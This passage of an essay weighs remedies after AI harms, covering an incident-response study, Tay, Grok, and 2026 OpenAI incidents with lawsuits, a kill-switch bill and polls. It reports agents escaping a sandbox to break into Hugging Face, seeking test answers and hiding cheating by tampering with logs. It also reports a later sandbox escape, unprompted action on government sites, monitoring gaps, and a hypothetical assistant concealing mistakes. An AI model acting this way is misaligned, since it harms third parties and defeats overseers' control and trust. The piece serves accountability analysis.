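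None of these positions requires proof that the triage program's values have changed, and the program probably has no values. The ordering assistant that concealed its mistake from a doctor is a harder case because it can pursue goals and discuss what it did. If its developer merely penalized concealment, as Nerantzi and Sartor's approach would allow, the assistant might report its mistakes when it expected someone to check and hide them when it didn't. Masley and Gogoshin could not accept that, since both want good conduct in use as well as in tests. They would need evidence about the assistant's values to predict how it will behave when nobody is checking. Cogley would also need that evidence because, on Cogley's account, the assistant has responded to blame only if it now treats concealment as wrong and avoids similar acts for that reason.

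## How remedies after real incidents were received

Most of the positions on the triage program allow the developer to retrain it, as long as someone tests the result and anyone who was careless is held responsible for their part. Real incidents show what companies and authorities actually do, and how the people affected respond. These responses are harder to interpret than experimental results, because critics react to the harm, the company and the remedy at once.

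### What usually follows an AI harm

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied 1,060 incidents added before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI controversies that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. The researchers picked out 671 that had led to concrete action, such as a refund or a redesign, and sorted the responses in 200 of these into ten kinds of action. They then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to look for those actions in every incident. On a sample that people had also checked, the model was right about 87% of the actions and 79% of the parties who took them.

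| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, prosecution, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
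| End of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

The lower figures are rough because the model's 13% error rate is larger than any of them. Even so, companies seem to have changed a system more than twice as often as they shut one down. They may have chosen whatever was cheapest, and their choices don't show that the public thought correcting a system was fairer than shutting it down.

Xiao and colleagues interpret these responses through three traditions. Punitive justice imposes consequences proportional to the harm, restorative justice focuses on what the people harmed need, and transformative justice tries to change the conditions that made the harm possible. Many actions fit more than one tradition, so the researchers grouped them by goal. Someone acknowledged the harm in 54% of incidents, and someone tried to establish who was responsible in 47%. Only 15% led to a penalty or compensation,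 and 28% led to a change in a product, a policy or a law.

Regulators and other public bodies imposed nearly all the penalties that Xiao and colleagues describe, and every penalty fell on a person or organisation rather than an AI system. Sweden's privacy authority, for example, fined the national police for using facial recognition without proper authorisation, while a German magazine dismissed its own editor over a fake interview written by an AI.

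Victims got little from most of these responses. Xiao and colleagues found almost no incident in which anyone had consulted the people affected about what to do. Those people appear mostly as complainants. Affected users went to court in 84 incidents, and affected people who had not used the system did so in 27. Xiao and colleagues write in their discussion that regulators and advocacy groups sued more often than those directly affected, but their counts show the opposite, with 23 incidents for regulators and 44 for advocacy groups. Based on these figures, the developer in the hospital case would most likely make a public statement and perhaps face an investigation. The widower would probably be neither compensated nor asked for his opinion.

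News reports miss private settlements, so companies may have compensated more victims than these counts include. The counts also don't measure whether any response satisfied a victim.

### Two chatbots and a break-in

The table compares four incidents that attracted wide attention. In the first two, a chatbot offended people. In the other two, AI agents, which are models that can take actions on computers by themselves, got out of an environment meant to contain them.

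| Incident | Harm | Remedy | Evidence offered | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Racist posts | Shutdown | None | Ridicule of Microsoft |
| xAI's Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | New instructions | The instructions themselves | Condemnation of the posts |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Break-in at another company | Pause, stricter isolation, more monitoring | Technical reports by OpenAI and outsiders | Demands for disclosure, a bill in Congress, lawsuits |
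| OpenAI's research model, September 2026 | Unauthorised internet access | Pause of 11 days, internet access blocked | Test in which agents tried to break out | More scrutiny from outside evaluators and California |

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and users got it to post racist messages. The company withdrew it within a day and apologised. Tay briefly came back online some days later, but it posted inappropriate messages again and Microsoft took it down for good. Xiao and colleagues cite Tay as an example of a company ending a product after several attempts to repair it had failed. They add that companies don't have to explain such decisions and that similar products may reappear. Microsoft released another chatbot, Zo, later that year. People who thought Tay's shutdown had settled the matter would then have had to decide whether Zo was a new system or an improved version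 of Tay.

In July 2025, the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X, some of them praising Hitler. The company deleted posts, apologised, and blamed a change to the code that gave Grok its instructions, rather than the underlying language model. xAI removed the code and said it would publish the new instructions, but it did not retrain the model or shut it down.

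Publishing a model's instructions lets outsiders see what the company has told it to do, but not how it will respond, because the same instructions could produce different posts in different conversations. Jewish organisations condemned the antisemitic messages, but that is little evidence of whether the repair was just.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, but they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the one program that connected it to the outside. The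 evidence suggests that they were looking for the answers to the test.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, which evaluates AI models, later told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Some 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter also said that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. METR's figures are estimates because some activity went unrecorded and the investigators used other AI agents to help read the logs (Exame, 2026, *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA*).

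Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other customers' models or data, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Nobody was hurt, so the reactions are a poor guide to what a bereaved family would want.

### What OpenAI changed, and its reasons for restarting

OpenAI promised measures that were mostly restrictions: better isolated sandboxes, less internet access, tighter control over its model files and more monitoring. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that the company had also moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026).

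Despite the restrictions, an agent running on an unreleased research model got out of its sandbox during training on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general later alleged that OpenAI noticed within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. If so, the added monitoring detected the escape but could not stop the run by itself.

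*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, its second halt in three months. The company announced the halt hours after disclosing that some of its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found information that the Securities and Exchange Commission had made public and posted it elsewhere on the internet, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

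OpenAI paused both the training and its own use of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the pause did more than delay new products. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded in several ways, and the company repaired the flaws they had used. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

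That wording doesn't rule out escape routes that take more effort. The test also examined the sandboxes, not the models' values. The agents had been told to try to escape, so their attempts don't show whether a model would still try during an ordinary task. Evidence that a model's values had changed would have to come from tests that can show the effects of retraining. A developer can reasonably restart on evidence about containment alone, but it must then keep the containment working for as long as it uses the model.

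The outside evidence was also incomplete. On October 22, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. On October 23, OpenAI announced that training had resumed three weeks earlier, on October 1.

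### What Hugging Face's chief executive asked for

After an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, the company's CEO, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and wanted OpenAI to release complete records of what the agents had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences against such attacks. He decided not to sue and did not ask OpenAI to delete or punish the model.

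In a television interview on August 2 (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026), Delangue compared the agents to a dishwasher, which people run without checking every step and which causes trouble if someone puts the wrong product in it. He said OpenAI's engineers had built an autonomous system and made mistakes. He wanted attacks like this one to remain illegal and the companies behind the agents to be accountable for them.

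What OpenAI owed depends partly on how the agents escaped. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* argues that OpenAI would owe an apology if an engineer had set up a sandbox wrongly, whereas a machine that escaped on its own would be a new problem for the whole field and could justify a fund for defences. The article attributes the second view to Delangue, although in the interview he spoke mostly of engineers' mistakes. The two views are compatible, because a faulty sandbox gave the agents a way out and the agents went looking for one.

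Delangue said the records he wanted would show what the engineers had asked for and what the agents had then done, and so whether the mistake was a person's, the system's or the AI's. Other people in the industry wanted similar information. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) lists questions such as what task the agents had, how they got out and why they chose Hugging Face. These demands resemble a family's wish to know why a patient died, and a company can meet them without doing anything to the model.

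Delangue is an unusual victim because his company had the engineers to reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and journalists wanted to hear from him. The widower could not reconstruct what the triage program did unless a court made the developer hand over its records. Delangue also has a commercial interest in his proposals. He wants wider access to open models, which anyone can download and run, and Hugging Face's business is hosting them. In September, the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion.

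### A government power to shut systems down

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to HotHardware, the bill would require developers of the most expensive systems to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running or shut down the whole system. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the incident. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

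The sponsors justify the bill as a way to keep AI under human control. In Financial Express's *AI kill switch coming soon?*, Representative Ted Lieu compares the proposed switch to those on jet skis and factory machines. As with those machines, the case for the switch does not depend on whether an AI system deserves to be shut down. An emergency order would also require the company to preserve the model's weights for investigators, so the model would be shut down but not deleted.

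The bill would probably have done little to stop the July attack. The agents' recorded actions ran from July 9 to July 13, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI did not disclose its role publicly until July 21, and the bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident. A shutdown order could have kept the models off during the investigation, which might have reassured people, but OpenAI had already begun to contain the problem. A shutdown switch also cannot turn off copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

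When the interviewer asked Delangue whether he wanted this bill, he didn't say yes or no. He said that keeping AI behind closed doors was not a solution, because the attack had come from models under test, and that companies should have to disclose such attacks. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* calls him "ambivalent" about the bill in its summary, although its headline also reports that he warned against a kill switch. His position is less contradictory than it sounds, because he wanted consequences for companies, and a shutdown order meant to protect the public is a poor way to impose them.

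Some people worry that harsh rules could discourage companies from admitting what their systems have done. An academic quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) wants policy to encourage rapid disclosure and joint repair above all. The concern is reasonable, but voluntary reporting can be incomplete. California alleges that OpenAI had made 27 incidents public by November, after telling investigators there had been more than 80.

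### Lawsuits against the company

On September 29, after the attack, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. The group did not ask for money. It wrote in its complaint that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the suit completely without merit but accepted that the breach was serious.

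At the Senate hearing the next day, Senator Josh Hawley summed up his view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it". The law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that negligence and product-liability law might already cover some cases, but that criminal statutes usually require proof of what a human intended. He suggested strict liability, under which a company pays even if nobody can show it was careless, where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule probably wouldn't cover the Hugging Face attack, which caused none of these harms. It would cover a fatal error by the hospital's ordering assistant, so the family could collect damages without proving fault.

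California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he mainly blamed the company rather than a rogue machine, calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. Bonta, at least, did not think the agents' autonomy made the company less blameworthy, which is relevant to the worry that companies will use AI systems as scapegoats.

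Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from those he considers unlawful, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. He is also asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only

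80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count violations differently and reach a far higher total. Still, the demands that OpenAI adopt new practices and give up profits probably matter more to a company of its size. No court has yet tested the allegations.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Altman admitted that the Hugging Face incident was a mistake but disputed Bonta's account. He argued that companies can make AI safe only by exposing it to real use, because some risks appear only then. That is a weak defence of this incident, because the agents reached the outside world during a test meant to isolate them from it.

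At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, including from dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. Those allegations resemble the hospital case more than a break-in at a technology company does. OpenAI again promised correction, saying it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

### Deleting a model to take away a gain

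US regulators have ordered companies to destroy models under disgorgement, the legal principle that a wrongdoer must give up what it gained from breaking the law. A model trained on illegally collected data is part of that gain, and regulators order its destruction for that reason rather than because the model deserves it.

The Federal Trade Commission applied this reasoning to Everalbum's photo app. In 2022, it reached a settlement with the company formerly known as Weight Watchers, which had collected children's data through a diet app without their parents' proper consent. The company had to pay a $1.5 million penalty. It also had to delete the data and destroy any algorithms it had built from them, neither of which it should ever have had.

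The commission's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to a case of harm by an AI system. The commission alleged that the chain's facial recognition had wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters, and that staff had then followed or accused them. Xiao and colleagues report that the company was banned from using facial recognition for five years as a result. The order also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. A falsely accused customer might well see that as the end of the system that had humiliated them, although the order was aimed at the company.

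The same reasoning would not support deleting the model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the model before the attack, so it was not a product of the break-in. A court could more easily order the company to destroy anything the agents had copied. Bonta's demand for profits follows the principle of disgorgement but does not extend to the model.

The widower could not rely on this principle either if the triage developer had obtained its training records lawfully. He would need another legal ground for deletion, such as proof that nobody could make the program safe.

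### What the September polls asked

Two national polls in September 2026 asked Americans about AI while the Hugging Face attack was still in the news. One, by Reuters and Ipsos, questioned 1,277 adults online and had a margin of error of three percentage points. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Slowing AI development would be good according to 55% and bad according to 13%. Most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards.

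CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

These results concern companies, regulation and the pace of development. They fit the finding that people place much of the blame on an AI system's makers, but they don't show what people think should happen to a system that has done harm. Someone who wants slower development might be content for OpenAI to retrain the research model, or might want it deleted. People who distrust AI companies might support retraining but still not believe a company that said the retraining had worked.

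If a pollster had described the July attack and asked which remedy would be fair, the answers would have depended partly on the timing. The Reuters/Ipsos poll ended on September 20, the day the research model got out of its sandbox, so its respondents had not yet heard that OpenAI's first set of restrictions had failed.
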